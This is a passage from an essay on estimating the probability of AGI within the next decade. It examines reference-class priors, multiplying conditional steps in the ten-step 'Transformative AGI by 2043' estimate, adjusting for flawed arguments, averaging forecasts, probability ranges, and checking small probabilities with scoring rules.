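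Karnofsky replies that the centuries are not alike. The world economy has grown more in the last two than in all the others combined, and the first programmable electronic computers are less than a century old. This seems right, at least for the question of when someone will build AGI. Counting the centuries before computers as failed attempts is like counting people who never took a drug as patients who had no reaction to it. He still ends up with a starting probability of about 1 in 1,000 for this century, roughly a hundred times lower than his own estimate, and accepts that he has to justify the difference.

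Karnofsky found two other objections weaker. One is that the world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, while AI that could automate scientific research might make it double every year. He said this made him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. Over thousands of years, though, growth has mostly accelerated, and in one extrapolation of that trend it becomes explosive between 2043 and 2065. The other objection is that people have repeatedly promised AGI too soon. Karnofsky thinks this happened mainly between 1956 and 1973, and that the enthusiasm of the early 1980s was more about commercial software for narrow tasks.

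Karnofsky took Davidson's model as a better starting point and considered its estimates "not much lower" than his own. For 2060, the model gives 13% and he gave about 50%, so he needed evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by nearly seven. For 2100, the model gives 20% and he gave two thirds, so he needed a factor of eight. Both factors are moderate, but larger than "not much lower" suggests.

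People who give lower numbers also need evidence. Starting from the 2.6% implied by an *f* of 1/300, reaching Bouchard's ceiling of 0.02% means dividing the odds by 135 (about 21 decibels), while reaching a 50% chance of AGI within the decade means multiplying them by 37. Someone who accepts that *f* therefore needs stronger evidence for Bouchard's ceiling than for an even chance. With an *f* of 1/3,000 the reverse is true, because reaching 0.02% takes a factor of only 16 and reaching 50% takes about 300.

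### Evidence for going lower or higher

Davidson deliberately built his model without using anything researchers know about how AI systems work or what they can do. He meant his numbers as a starting point for forecasters to adjust using that knowledge, some of which could justify a much lower number.

The best evidence would be a reliable measure of how much progress towards AGI remains and how fast researchers are making it. Engineers could forecast the number of transistors on a chip because it rose steadily for decades. If a similar measure showed AGI to be a century away at the current rate, a probability well below 1% for the next ten years would be reasonable. That estimate would depend on whether the measure tracked progress towards AGI and whether the rate might change.

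The absence of early signs can also be strong evidence that something won't happen soon. We can be nearly certain that nobody will found a large colony on Mars next year, because the preparations would already be obvious. Davidson made the same argument about AGI in 2021, when he judged that AI systems were not close to matching people at running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research. He thought this should lower the probability for the next few years, but anyone who repeats the argument has to check whether it still holds for current systems. The absence of signs also lowers the probability only for the years it bears on. Someone who ruled out AGI for the first five of the ten years from 2026, and knew nothing about the rest, would only lower the model's estimate from 2.6% to 1.3%.

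To lower the probability of AGI within ten years from 2.6% to 0.02%, a forecaster needs evidence that is 135 times as likely if AGI won't arrive in that time as if it will. Suppose the evidence is that current systems learn too slowly from examples. Even if this weakness were present in every world where AGI doesn't arrive within ten years, it would have to be present in fewer than 1 in 135 of the worlds where it does. The forecaster would need to explain why researchers could hardly ever fix the problem or get around it within a decade. A list of problems like Bouchard's could have the same effect if the problems were independent and researchers had to solve all of them.

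A stricter definition of AGI also lowers the estimated probability, though Davidson admits that his method is too rough to reflect small changes in the definition. Unlike Davidson, Bouchard requires AGI to learn from as few examples as a person does, which could explain some of the gap between their estimates.

Other evidence could raise the estimate. Davidson mentions surveys in which AI experts gave higher probabilities than his model did, and economic models in which growth accelerates this century. The estimate could also rise if research or computing grew faster than he assumed, or if AI systems quickly mastered tasks people had expected to take decades. To raise it from 2.6% to 10%, the evidence would need to be only about four times as likely if AGI will arrive within ten years as if it won't.

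## Does multiplying step by step give a trustworthy small number?

A forecaster can also reach a small number by listing the problems that researchers must all solve, estimating the chance of solving each one, and multiplying. FiveThirtyEight's 1 in 5,000 for McMullin was in effect a 0.2% chance of getting a vote in the House multiplied by an assumed 10% chance of winning it.

The rule behind such calculations is the chain rule. For three steps it is

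P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a young rower has a 10% chance of making the national team and a 1% chance of winning an Olympic medal. She can win a medal only if she makes the team, so her chance of a medal once she is in it is 10%, and her chance of doing both is 10% of 10%, or 1%. Multiplying the two original numbers would give 0.1%, which is ten times too low.

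### Where the method works

Engineers use the chain rule in fault trees. They put an accident, such as a reactor losing its cooling, at the top of a diagram and work down to the failures that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities of failures that must all happen, and add them when any one failure would be enough. Adding is accurate when the probabilities are small. If each of two pumps fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail once in a million attempts.

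Engineers can get that number without observing a million emergencies, because they can test each pump thousands of times. But they can't assume the pumps fail independently. If both pumps depend on one power supply that fails once in 10,000 attempts, both will stop at least that often, which is 100 times the rate they would get by multiplying. So engineers need a failure record for each part and a careful search for shared causes.

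### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Forecasters of AGI have no such records, but some multiply anyway. The best-known example is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry to a 2023 Open Philanthropy essay contest. It sets a high bar by requiring AI to do nearly all valuable human work for $25 an hour or less, including the cost of any robot body. The contest's judges had put the chance of such AI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, divided the outcome into ten steps.

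| Step, by 2043 | Probability given the earlier steps | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | nobody knows how yet |
| AGI learns faster than people do | 40% | many skills need slow practice in the real world |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | costs must fall about 100,000-fold |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | robots still struggle with basic tasks |
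| Industry builds enough chips and power plants | 46% | factories take years to build |
| Regulation causes no decisive delay | 70% | governments may fear unrest and job losses |
| AI itself causes no decisive delay | 90% | advanced AI may advise people to slow down |
| War causes no decisive delay | 70% | China may invade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made |
| Pandemics cause no decisive delay | 90% | engineered diseases |
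| Depression causes no decisive delay | 95% | investment may dry up |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | |

The lowest number, 16%, depends on an estimate of how much computation the human brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, which would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour on rented chips in 2023. They expected better chips to cut this cost by a factor of 10 to 100. The rest of the saving would have to come from AGI needing much less computation than a brain. They had little idea how much AGI would need, so they spread their probability evenly over ten levels, from a hundred-thousandth of the brain's computation or less to a hundred thousand times as much or more.

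They regarded several of these numbers as generous, calling the 60% optimistic and saying the 40% might be too high. They invited readers to substitute their own numbers and predicted that few would get above 10%. Setting both software steps and all five delay steps to 100% still gives only 4.4%.

A product of probabilities can't be higher than its smallest factor, so anyone who accepts the 16% can't get a result above 16%, whatever probabilities they give the other nine steps. Those nine steps matter because there are so many of them. The ten probabilities have the same product as ten steps of about 58% each, and fairly small changes to that figure change the product a lot.

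| Probability of each step | Five steps | Ten steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 6.6% | 0.4% | 0.002% |
| 75% | 24% | 5.6% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

Two people who both think a step is more likely than not might give it probabilities of 58% and 75%. If each person uses the same probability for ten steps and multiplies, their results differ by a factor of 13.

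### What has happened since 2023

Events have tested the step about chips most directly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that in early 2023 Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, was earning about $16 billion a year from data centres. They considered what would happen if this kept growing at 50% a year, a rate they called "blistering". Nvidia reported about $115 billion from data centres for the year to January 2025, roughly three times what that rate would have produced, and the figure grew by around two thirds the following year. The 46% now looks low, although chip production has probably grown more slowly than revenue, since Nvidia also sells more expensive chips, and three years of growth don't guarantee fifteen.

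The probabilities for the delay steps have hardly changed. China has not invaded Taiwan, but Metaculus forecasters had given an invasion by 2025 a 5% chance. If the risk of a decisive war is the same every year, getting through the first three of twenty years without one raises the chance of avoiding one for the whole period from 70% to only 74%.

Nobody has tested the 16%, because nobody knows how much computation AGI needs. The estimates for the two software steps rest on evidence from 2023, such as driverless-car companies closing down and GPT-4's made-up answers. They need updating with evidence from current systems before anyone uses them.

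### Were the later steps really conditional?

The usual criticism of such calculations comes from Yudkowsky's *The multiple stage fallacy*. He defines the fallacy as listing many stages, giving each a moderate probability, and ending up with a tiny product for something that isn't so unlikely. In August 2015, for example, Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and put his overall chance at 2%. Trump won the nomination.

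Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's main explanation, that people don't really imagine the earlier stages succeeding. Silver probably pictured the Trump of August 2015 at every stage. He should have asked what he would think of Trump's chances after watching him survive the first five stages. If the first stage had a 50% chance and the later ones 70%, 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%, the product would have been 20%.

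Fear of overconfidence makes forecasters more likely to set the probability of each step too low. In late March, prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance, which implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that those two figures might have sounded overconfident without the market. A forecaster who never goes above 80% for any step will give ten steps at most an 11% chance of all happening, even if each one is nearly certain.

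Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about Silver's mistake and argued that they had avoided it. For instance, they assumed that a world close to transformative AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world and face a higher risk of war. As a check, they applied the same method to 2100 and got 41%. That result shows that the framework can produce a high number, but not that the 2043 probabilities are properly conditional on the earlier steps.

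The paper's estimate probably leaves out a link between at least two of its steps. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that if companies were already expanding chip production on a huge scale, a smaller share of it would be in Taiwan, so an invasion would do less damage. One of the paper's authors called this a great criticism and said the estimate might depend too much on where factories are today.

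The other is the 46% for chips and power. About 10 of the 16 percentage points in the cost step come from the case where AGI needs no more than a hundred-thousandth of a brain's computation. AGI that needs so little computation also needs fewer chips. But the chips and power step gives equal weight to seven levels of demand, from under 100,000 silicon wafers to over a billion. Leaving out the two highest levels would raise the 46% to 64%.

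These corrections leave the total below 1%. If the chance of avoiding a decisive war also rises from 70% to 85%, the total goes from 0.4% to just under 0.7%. The brain estimate matters more. Ajeya Cotra's earlier report on the same question put the brain at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, five powers of ten lower. Centring the same ten levels on her figure would raise the cost step from 16% to about 65%. With all three changes, the total is nearly 3%.

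Christiano criticized the higher brain estimate on the forum. He read it as implying that each firing of a synapse, a connection between brain cells, was equivalent to one to ten million computer operations. Matching human vision should then have taken millions of times more computation than anyone had used, yet AI systems already matched people on a range of visual tasks. Sanders replied that they did not think AGI had to simulate neurons precisely. That is consistent with the paper, which says cheap AGI would almost certainly use far less computation than a brain. But if so, the evidence from vision is a reason to give the lower levels more than an equal share.

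### Does every step have to succeed?

Christiano's broader objection was that failing most of the ten items would only make AGI harder or later, so AGI could still arrive if some of them went badly. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five independent random numbers is above its average by calculating the chance that all five numbers are above theirs. If the numbers follow bell curves, the first probability is 50% and the second is 1 in 32, or about 3%, so the estimate would be too low by a factor of 16.

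AGI could resemble the sum, because a very good algorithm might make up for expensive chips, and a very capable AI might get useful work out of clumsy robots. Sanders answered that he and Allyn-Feuer had multiplied conditional probabilities, which the example ignored. Christiano replied that conditioning doesn't help, and he was right about the example. Even if every conditional probability is correct, multiplying them gives the probability that all the steps succeed, which is too low if the outcome doesn't require them all. The cost step avoids this problem, as Christiano acknowledged, because it lets efficient software compensate for slow progress in chips. The other steps mostly don't allow for such trade-offs.

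Both sides traced much of their disagreement to how far AI would speed up its own development. Christiano expected AI that automates research to speed up several steps together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that a shortage of money limits research more than a shortage of clever people does, and that factories take years to build no matter who designs them. They also noted that steam engines made their own fuel, coal, cheaper to mine, yet British output per person never grew by more than 1% a year in the eighteenth century.

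Yudkowsky ends *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* by advising readers never to reason this way. That goes too far, since the chain rule is a theorem and fault trees depend on it. Kaufman objected that Yudkowsky had only two examples, Silver's forecast and Kaufman's own estimate of whether cryonics (freezing dead people for later revival) would work. Nobody can check the cryonics estimate yet. Kaufman added that businesses often multiply steps to predict how many people will become customers, and that this works better than guessing the total. But businesses can count how many people get past each step. Their success supports the method where such data exist, and AGI forecasters don't have such data.

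### Splitting an event changes the estimate

Dividing an event into parts can change people's estimates even when the parts add no information. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students about causes of death. One group gave "natural causes" an average of 58%. Another group judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%, although both descriptions cover the same deaths. Spelling out the parts, which psychologists call unpacking, probably reminds people of cases they would otherwise forget.

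A list of ten hurdles splits failure into specific ways AGI could miss the deadline, such as bad algorithms, expensive chips or a war, and each one makes failure easier to imagine. A list of ten ways to succeed might have led the same people to give a higher probability.

People also neglect whatever a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers removed some of the main branches, people should have moved all of the missing probability to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part. A forecaster who looks at ten hurdles may similarly give too little weight to routes around them. This problem is separate from the chance that the whole argument is wrong.

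A forecaster can check for unpacking by merging steps and estimating again. If they give 58% to a step and then split it into two equally likely halves, each half should get about 76%, because 76% of 76% is 58%. If they give each half 58% instead, their estimate for the whole step falls to 34%, though they have learned nothing new.

### The opposite error

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* explains that listing routes to an outcome can inflate its probability in the same way. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 minus the chance that they all fail, the same calculation as for years with a constant yearly risk. Ten routes that each really have a 1% chance give a total of 9.6%. Someone who finds 1% overconfident and says 5% for each gets 40%. Someone who refuses to go below 1% for anything and lists 100 far-fetched routes gets 63%. Assuming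 independence inflates the total further when the routes share an obstacle, because whatever blocks one will probably block the others too.

A forum commenter thought the ten-step estimate was one-sided because it listed events that could delay AGI but none that could speed it up, such as the opposite of a depression. He kept the original numbers and added three events that could speed it up, supposing that each had a 5% chance of putting AGI back on schedule. This raised the total from 0.4% to about 14%.

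Almost all of that 14% comes from the three new numbers, and the commenter's only evidence for them was their similarity to the delays. If each event has a 1% chance, the total is about 3%, and with 0.1% it is 0.7%. He also conceded that speeding AGI up might be harder than delaying it. If the first five steps have only a 1% chance of happening by 2043, as the paper estimates, then in most scenarios without AGI by that date it is still decades away, and a boom would have to bring it forward by that much.

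## How much should the chance of being wrong about the argument add?

Every number in a ten-step estimate could be a proper conditional probability, and the total could still be wrong because the forecaster misunderstood what AGI requires or overlooked a route to it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined this problem in scientists' estimates of catastrophic risks. If a report gives a disaster one chance in a billion, they argue, that is its probability only if the report's argument is sound. The reader needs a number that also covers the case where it isn't:

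P(event) = P(event if sound) × P(sound) + P(event if unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a reader thinks the report has one chance in 1,000 of containing a critical flaw, and that if it does, the disaster has one chance in 1,000 of happening. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure of one in a billion. If the disaster did happen, the report would be much more likely to have been flawed than correct.

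The same calculation works for AGI. Suppose an argument puts AGI by 2034 at 0.02%, the argument has a 5% chance of failing, and AGI would then have a probability of 5%:

0.02% × 95% + 5% × 5% = 0.019% + 0.25% ≈ 0.27%

The total is about thirteen times the argument's own figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so even an argument that ruled out AGI completely would lower the total only to 0.25%. The correction matters much less for larger estimates. Under the same assumptions, the ten-step estimate of 0.4% would rise only to 0.63%.

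| Chance that the argument fails | Total if AGI then has 0.3% | Total if AGI then has 5% | Total if AGI then has 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.020% | 0.025% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 0.023% | 0.07% | 0.52% |
| 5% | 0.034% | 0.27% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 0.076% | 1.0% | 10% |

### How often are arguments wrong?

Ord and colleagues collected error rates from several fields. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database, but a statistical model suggested the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff got the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong, and audits of working spreadsheets found error rates of around 88%.

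These figures don't measure the chance that a paper's conclusion is false. Most of the errors in the 11% came from rounding and copying and probably changed few conclusions. But retraction rates miss many bad arguments, because journals retract a paper only when someone notices a serious flaw. The figures are also from 2008 or earlier, and many come from medicine. Still, they make it hard to claim that a new argument has only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, unless we have some special reason to trust it.

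An argument can fail in its calculations, its model or its theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers, who understood the physics, had neglected one form of lithium in their model. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because his theory was incomplete, since nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. Bouchard's case against AGI contains almost no arithmetic, so the main risk is an error in its model or theory. For example, researchers might find a way around one of her six problems, or AGI might not require solving them all.

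### Two particle colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, some people feared that it would produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert the Earth into more of itself. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature, and physicists used this fact in 1999 to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the physicists' analysis. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the analysis would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one, which is more than a million times the physicists' upper limit on the risk.

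The reasoning did have a gap. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to observe it if such an accident had destroyed it. But their corrected limit on the risk was one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. A flawed argument can still have a correct conclusion, so estimating the risk requires both the chance that the argument is flawed and the probability of the event if it is.

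The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider was that it might make black holes that would destroy the Earth. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that it was safe. Black holes that small should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and then those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and destroyed it long ago. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praised this approach because each argument covers the failure of the one before. If three independent arguments each had a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all three would fail is one in a million, although a mistake shared between them would make that more likely.

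They still thought the case was incomplete. As an illustration, they assumed society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. A disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, so its probability would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the probability of a disaster in that event would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had justified so low a number.

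Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke in Oxford of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰. That may be a fair estimate of the risk if the physics is correct. To hold it as an overall probability, someone would have to think a disaster almost as unlikely if the physics is wrong.

### What is left when an argument fails

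In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, Scott Alexander (2010) imagined an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. A reader who knows nothing else about the election should be much less confident than that, because programmers make mistakes and website staff swap candidates' numbers more often than once in a billion times. Alexander argued that if the model is broken, the reader should return to the probability they would have given without it, which he took to be 50%. The chance of a mistake should therefore lower their confidence, even if a mistake could just as easily have made the model's number too low.

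A less extreme case came days before the 2016 US presidential election. The Princeton Election Consortium's *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* defended a 98–99% chance that Hillary Clinton would win, but acknowledged that a more conservative assumption would give about 95%. That change alone raises Donald Trump's chance from 1–2% to about 5%, a factor of 2.5 to 5. A reader who saw a 10% chance that the model was worthless, and who would have called the race even without it, should have given Trump about a 6% chance.

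For AGI, the equivalent starting point is the probability a person would give without the argument, rather than 50%. One example is the 2.6% from Davidson's simple model for the ten years from 2026. If an argument for a probability of 0.02% has a 5% chance of failing, and failure means going back to 2.6%, the overall probability is about 0.15%.

As Alexander pointed out, an argument with a 99% chance of being sound can lower a probability by at most a factor of 100, because the prior still applies in the other 1% of cases. Going from 2.6% to Bouchard's ceiling of 0.02% takes a factor of about 130, so someone who does this must be at least 99.2% sure of the argument, even if AGI would be impossible were the argument sound. Someone who starts at 0.32%, the figure Davidson's model gives with a first-year probability of 1 in 3,000, needs to be only about 94% sure.

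When an argument fails, the probability people should hold can differ from their prior. For example, if the case against AGI is that machines can't learn from a few examples, a machine that can is evidence for AGI, and the probability should end up higher than it was before people heard the case.

### Ninety-five per cent sure of 0.02%

Bouchard said she was over 95% confident that the probability was below 0.02%. One commenter tried to combine the two figures into a single probability and got roughly 0.001%, a tenth of the 0.01% in the middle of her range, but doubted that she believed anything so low.

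That figure is the lowest the claim allows. Suppose she gives a 95% chance to the right probability being zero and a 5% chance to its being exactly 0.02%. The average is 5% of 0.02%, or 0.001%. The average is highest, at about 5%, if she instead gives a 95% chance to its being just under 0.02% and a 5% chance to its being 100%. So "95% confident that it is below 0.02%" is consistent with any single probability from 0.001% to about 5%. The answer depends almost entirely on what she would believe if she were wrong about the ceiling, which she hasn't said.

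The commenter also suggested a clearer version, in which Bouchard could be 95% confident that, after studying the question ten times as long, she would give a probability between 0% and 0.02%. But this doesn't avoid the arithmetic, because a coherent person's present credence is the average of the credences they expect to reach. If Bouchard thought there was a 5% chance that more study would bring her to 5%, her probability should already be at least 0.25%.

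### Does this protect absurd claims?

If every argument might fail, it can seem that no claim should get a very small probability. A commenter on Alexander's essay mockingly asked whether someone should calculate the risk that mathematics will destroy the world. Another proposed a game in which players try to disprove that saying "Abracadabra" has a 99.99% chance of ending the world. A third complained that people call a one-in-ten-billion credence in God too low only because they worry about human overconfidence in general.

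A minimum probability of 0.25% couldn't apply to every claim either. As with the 1% minimum in the lottery, the probabilities of enough incompatible claims would add up to more than 100%.

We can answer both objections by going back to the prior probability. In a lottery with a billion players, Bob has one chance in a billion. The draw might be rigged, but we have no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else, so his chance stays the same. Someone who initially gave the "Abracadabra" claim one chance in a trillion doesn't have to raise that probability when a clever disproof fails. Ord and colleagues gave a similar reply to the worry that their method would forbid dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to the pencil seems just as dangerous.

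Unlike Bob's ticket, AGI by 2034 covers an enormous number of possible histories, and large companies are trying to bring it about. A person can still defend a low prior, but needs reasons, such as a reference class.

A more serious difficulty is that the probability of the event if the argument fails is often a guess. A commenter on Alexander's essay argued that the theory behind the fear of tiny black holes also predicts that they evaporate. If the theory is nonsense, there are probably no such black holes, and the danger is lower. This is a good point, but they might still form and last under some other theory. Ord and colleagues admitted that they had very little idea what the number should be. In the table above, a 5% chance of failure gives an overall probability anywhere from 0.034% to 2.5%, depending on this guess. A forecaster who uses the formula still has to guess, but other people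 can see the guess and dispute it.

Ord and colleagues also applied their reasoning to their own argument. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value, a report's estimate of one in a billion would still rise to about one in ten million.

### The surprise of 2018 to 2025

Byrnes used the language models of 2025, which people in 2018 would have called extremely unlikely, to illustrate the chance that a confident argument fails. He imagined telling an observer in 2018 about an approach to AI that then consisted of little more than a paper or two. Within seven years, companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it, and the resulting systems would pass doctoral exams in every field and solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The best AI in 2018 could not pass a school science test for thirteen-year-olds.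 Byrnes did not expect language models to become AGI, but he argued that an unknown successor might go from obscurity to AGI just as quickly. He suggested starting with a probability near 50% that this would take seven years or less.

Bouchard answered that if language models do lead to AGI, seven years were not enough, because AGI had not arrived. If they don't, she said, their progress shows only that a lot can happen in seven years, which she already knew. She also gave examples of slower progress. By her dating, 41 years passed between backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, and AlexNet, the image-recognition system that made them popular. She admitted that the result depends on the start and end points one picks, and that her own view was an intuition from watching the field.

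She was right that rapid progress isn't the same as AGI, but Byrnes only needed an example where the feeling of "extremely unlikely" had been wrong, not one where AGI arrived. His example is a good one, though the observer is imaginary. It can't show how often the feeling is wrong, because he chose it knowing how it turned out. Many other predictions that would have sounded just as absurd in 2018 did not come true.

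The exchange also showed a problem with Bouchard's total. She thought AGI needed a new approach, so her probability had to be roughly the chance that someone had found that approach or soon would, multiplied by the chance of developing it in time. If the chance of developing it in time is 50%, as Byrnes suggested, the chance of discovery must be below 0.04% to keep the total under 0.02%. If the chance of developing it in time is 1%, the chance of discovery must still be below 2%. Bouchard called the chance of discovery "basically unknowable". Someone who can't rule out that it is 50% needs the chance of developing the approach in time to be below 0.04%, and Bouchard had only her intuition to support a number that low.

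### Averaging across views

A reader who can't decide between Bouchard and Byrnes could average their numbers in more than one way. If one forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance and another gives it a much lower one, the reader can average the two probabilities, or convert them to log-odds, average those and convert the result back to a probability.

| Lower forecast | Average of the probabilities | Average of the log-odds |
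|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.02% | 5.0% | 0.47% |
| 1 in a million | 5.0% | 0.033% |
| 0 | 5.0% | 0 |

When one of two forecasts is close to zero, the average of the probabilities is about half the higher one, however small the lower one is. Averaging the log-odds instead gives a result that keeps falling toward zero as the lower forecast does, and a forecast of exactly zero makes the result zero regardless of the other forecast. In a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about the risk of an AI catastrophe, one set of survey-based forecasts came to 1.6% when averaged as log-odds and 9.65% when averaged as probabilities.

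When we are unsure which of two views is true, averaging their probabilities is correct. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between two urns of 100 balls, one with 49 red balls and the other with 1. The chance of drawing red is 25%. Averaging the log-odds gives 9%, and anyone who bet at those odds would lose money over time. The formula for a flawed argument is the same kind of average, but with unequal chances for the two cases.

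Combining several people's judgements is less clear-cut. If they are all roughly estimating the same quantity, averaging log-odds has the advantage of treating 0.02% and one in a million as different opinions. One participant in the forum debate proposed first combining experts' estimates using odds, then averaging probabilities over any remaining uncertainty before placing a bet.

*In defence of epistemic modesty* recommends keeping two credences separate. Someone might have a credence of 80% based on their own judgement, but 60% after taking account of what equally well-informed people think. It suggests that the unadjusted credence is usually more useful to publish, because readers who combine many people's adjusted credences will count the same opinions repeatedly. Bouchard, who had worried about drifting towards other people's forecasts, could have published her own low number and still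 used a higher one for decisions.

### Reporting a range

Advocates of imprecise probabilities think that weak evidence doesn't justify any single number. They would represent a belief by a set of probabilities, one for each combination of assumptions they can't reasonably rule out. Suppose the argument for 0.02% has between a 1% and a 10% chance of failing, and the probability of AGI if it fails is between 0.3% and 10%. The lowest combination gives 0.023% and the highest gives 1.02%, so they would report a range from about 0.02% to 1%.

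On a common interpretation, the ends of the range are betting prices. This person would pay up to 23p for a ticket that pays £1,000 if AGI arrives by 2034, and would sell one for £10.20 or more. They could reasonably refuse to trade at prices in between. De Finetti's method, by contrast, requires one price for both buying and selling.

A range better reflects how little is behind the estimate, but its ends are guesses too, and it may not settle what to do. The $1 million precaution against a $2 billion loss would save about $460,000 on average at one end and $20 million at the other. A cautious person might decide by the upper end, while some advocates of ranges would accept either choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) grants that the probabilities in risk management are often "imprecise, contested" and drawn from experts' qualitative judgements, but argues that people have to work with them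 whenever doing nothing is one of the options. Ord later took a middle course. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he gave single figures for the risks facing humanity but asked readers to rely only on their order of magnitude.

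## How can small probabilities be checked against what happens?

Ord's advice to rely only on an estimate's order of magnitude is useful if forecasters can at least get that right. Checking their calibration would test this. A hundred forecasts of 30% would usually be enough to show that the forecaster should have said 50%. Checking forecasts of 0.1% takes hundreds or thousands of them, and the tournaments and markets that collect forecasts are bad at recording probabilities that small.

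### Three hundred forecasts without a surprise

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.1% to each of 300 unrelated events, and none of them happens. By the rule of three, this record shows only that the true rate is probably below about 1%.

| True rate | Events expected in 300 | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.06 | 94% |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 22% |
| 1% | 3 | 4.9% |

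If every event really had a 0.5% chance, the forecaster's numbers were five times too low, yet the chance that none of the events would happen was still more than one in five.

A single surprise wouldn't settle whether 0.1% is right either. Even if 0.1% is the right probability for every event, there is a 26% chance that at least one of the 300 happens. The chance that none of them happens is 15 times as high at a true rate of 0.1% as at 1%. If the next event then happened, which is ten times as likely at 1%, the full record would be only 1.5 times as likely at 0.1% as at 1%.

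Lower probabilities need longer records to check. To favour Bouchard's later ceiling of 0.02% over her original 0.1% by a factor of 15, a forecaster would need a record of about 3,400 possible events, none of which happened. Even if 0.02% were right, there would be about an even chance that at least one of them would happen.

The events also have to be independent, like the football fan's equally confident predictions. Forecasts about 300 banks may provide little more evidence than a forecast about one, because a financial crisis could ruin many of them at once. If 300 people each give AGI by 2034 a probability of 0.1%, their forecasts are all about the same event, so the outcome provides only one observation.

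### What a scoring rule rewards

Tournaments usually grade forecasters with the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty for a 0% forecast of an event that then happens. Lower is better under both rules. Both are "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they believe.

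A proper rule can still be almost indifferent to some mistakes. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the mistake adds on average

Brier: (*p* − *q*)²

logarithmic: *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

| True probability | Forecast | Average Brier cost | Average logarithmic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.0000006 | 0.0008 |
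| 1% | 1 in a million | 0.0001 | 0.082 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.010 |

Under the Brier score, saying 40% instead of 50% on one question carries the same penalty as saying 0.1% instead of 1% on 123 questions. A contestant with limited time should therefore spend it on the questions near 50%. Under the logarithmic score, one mistake of either kind carries a similar penalty.

The best-known forecasts of this kind come from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency and identified the first superforecasters. *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's early rules. Forecasters gave probabilities to two decimal places, knew they would be graded by Brier score, where lower is better, and could see the 20 best scores on a leaderboard. Someone who thought an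 event had a 0.1% chance had to enter either 0 or 0.01. Compared with entering 0.1% itself, entering 0 would raise their expected score by one millionth, and entering 0.01 would raise it by 81 millionths. The rules therefore gave forecasters a small incentive to enter 0 for events they considered very unlikely but possible.

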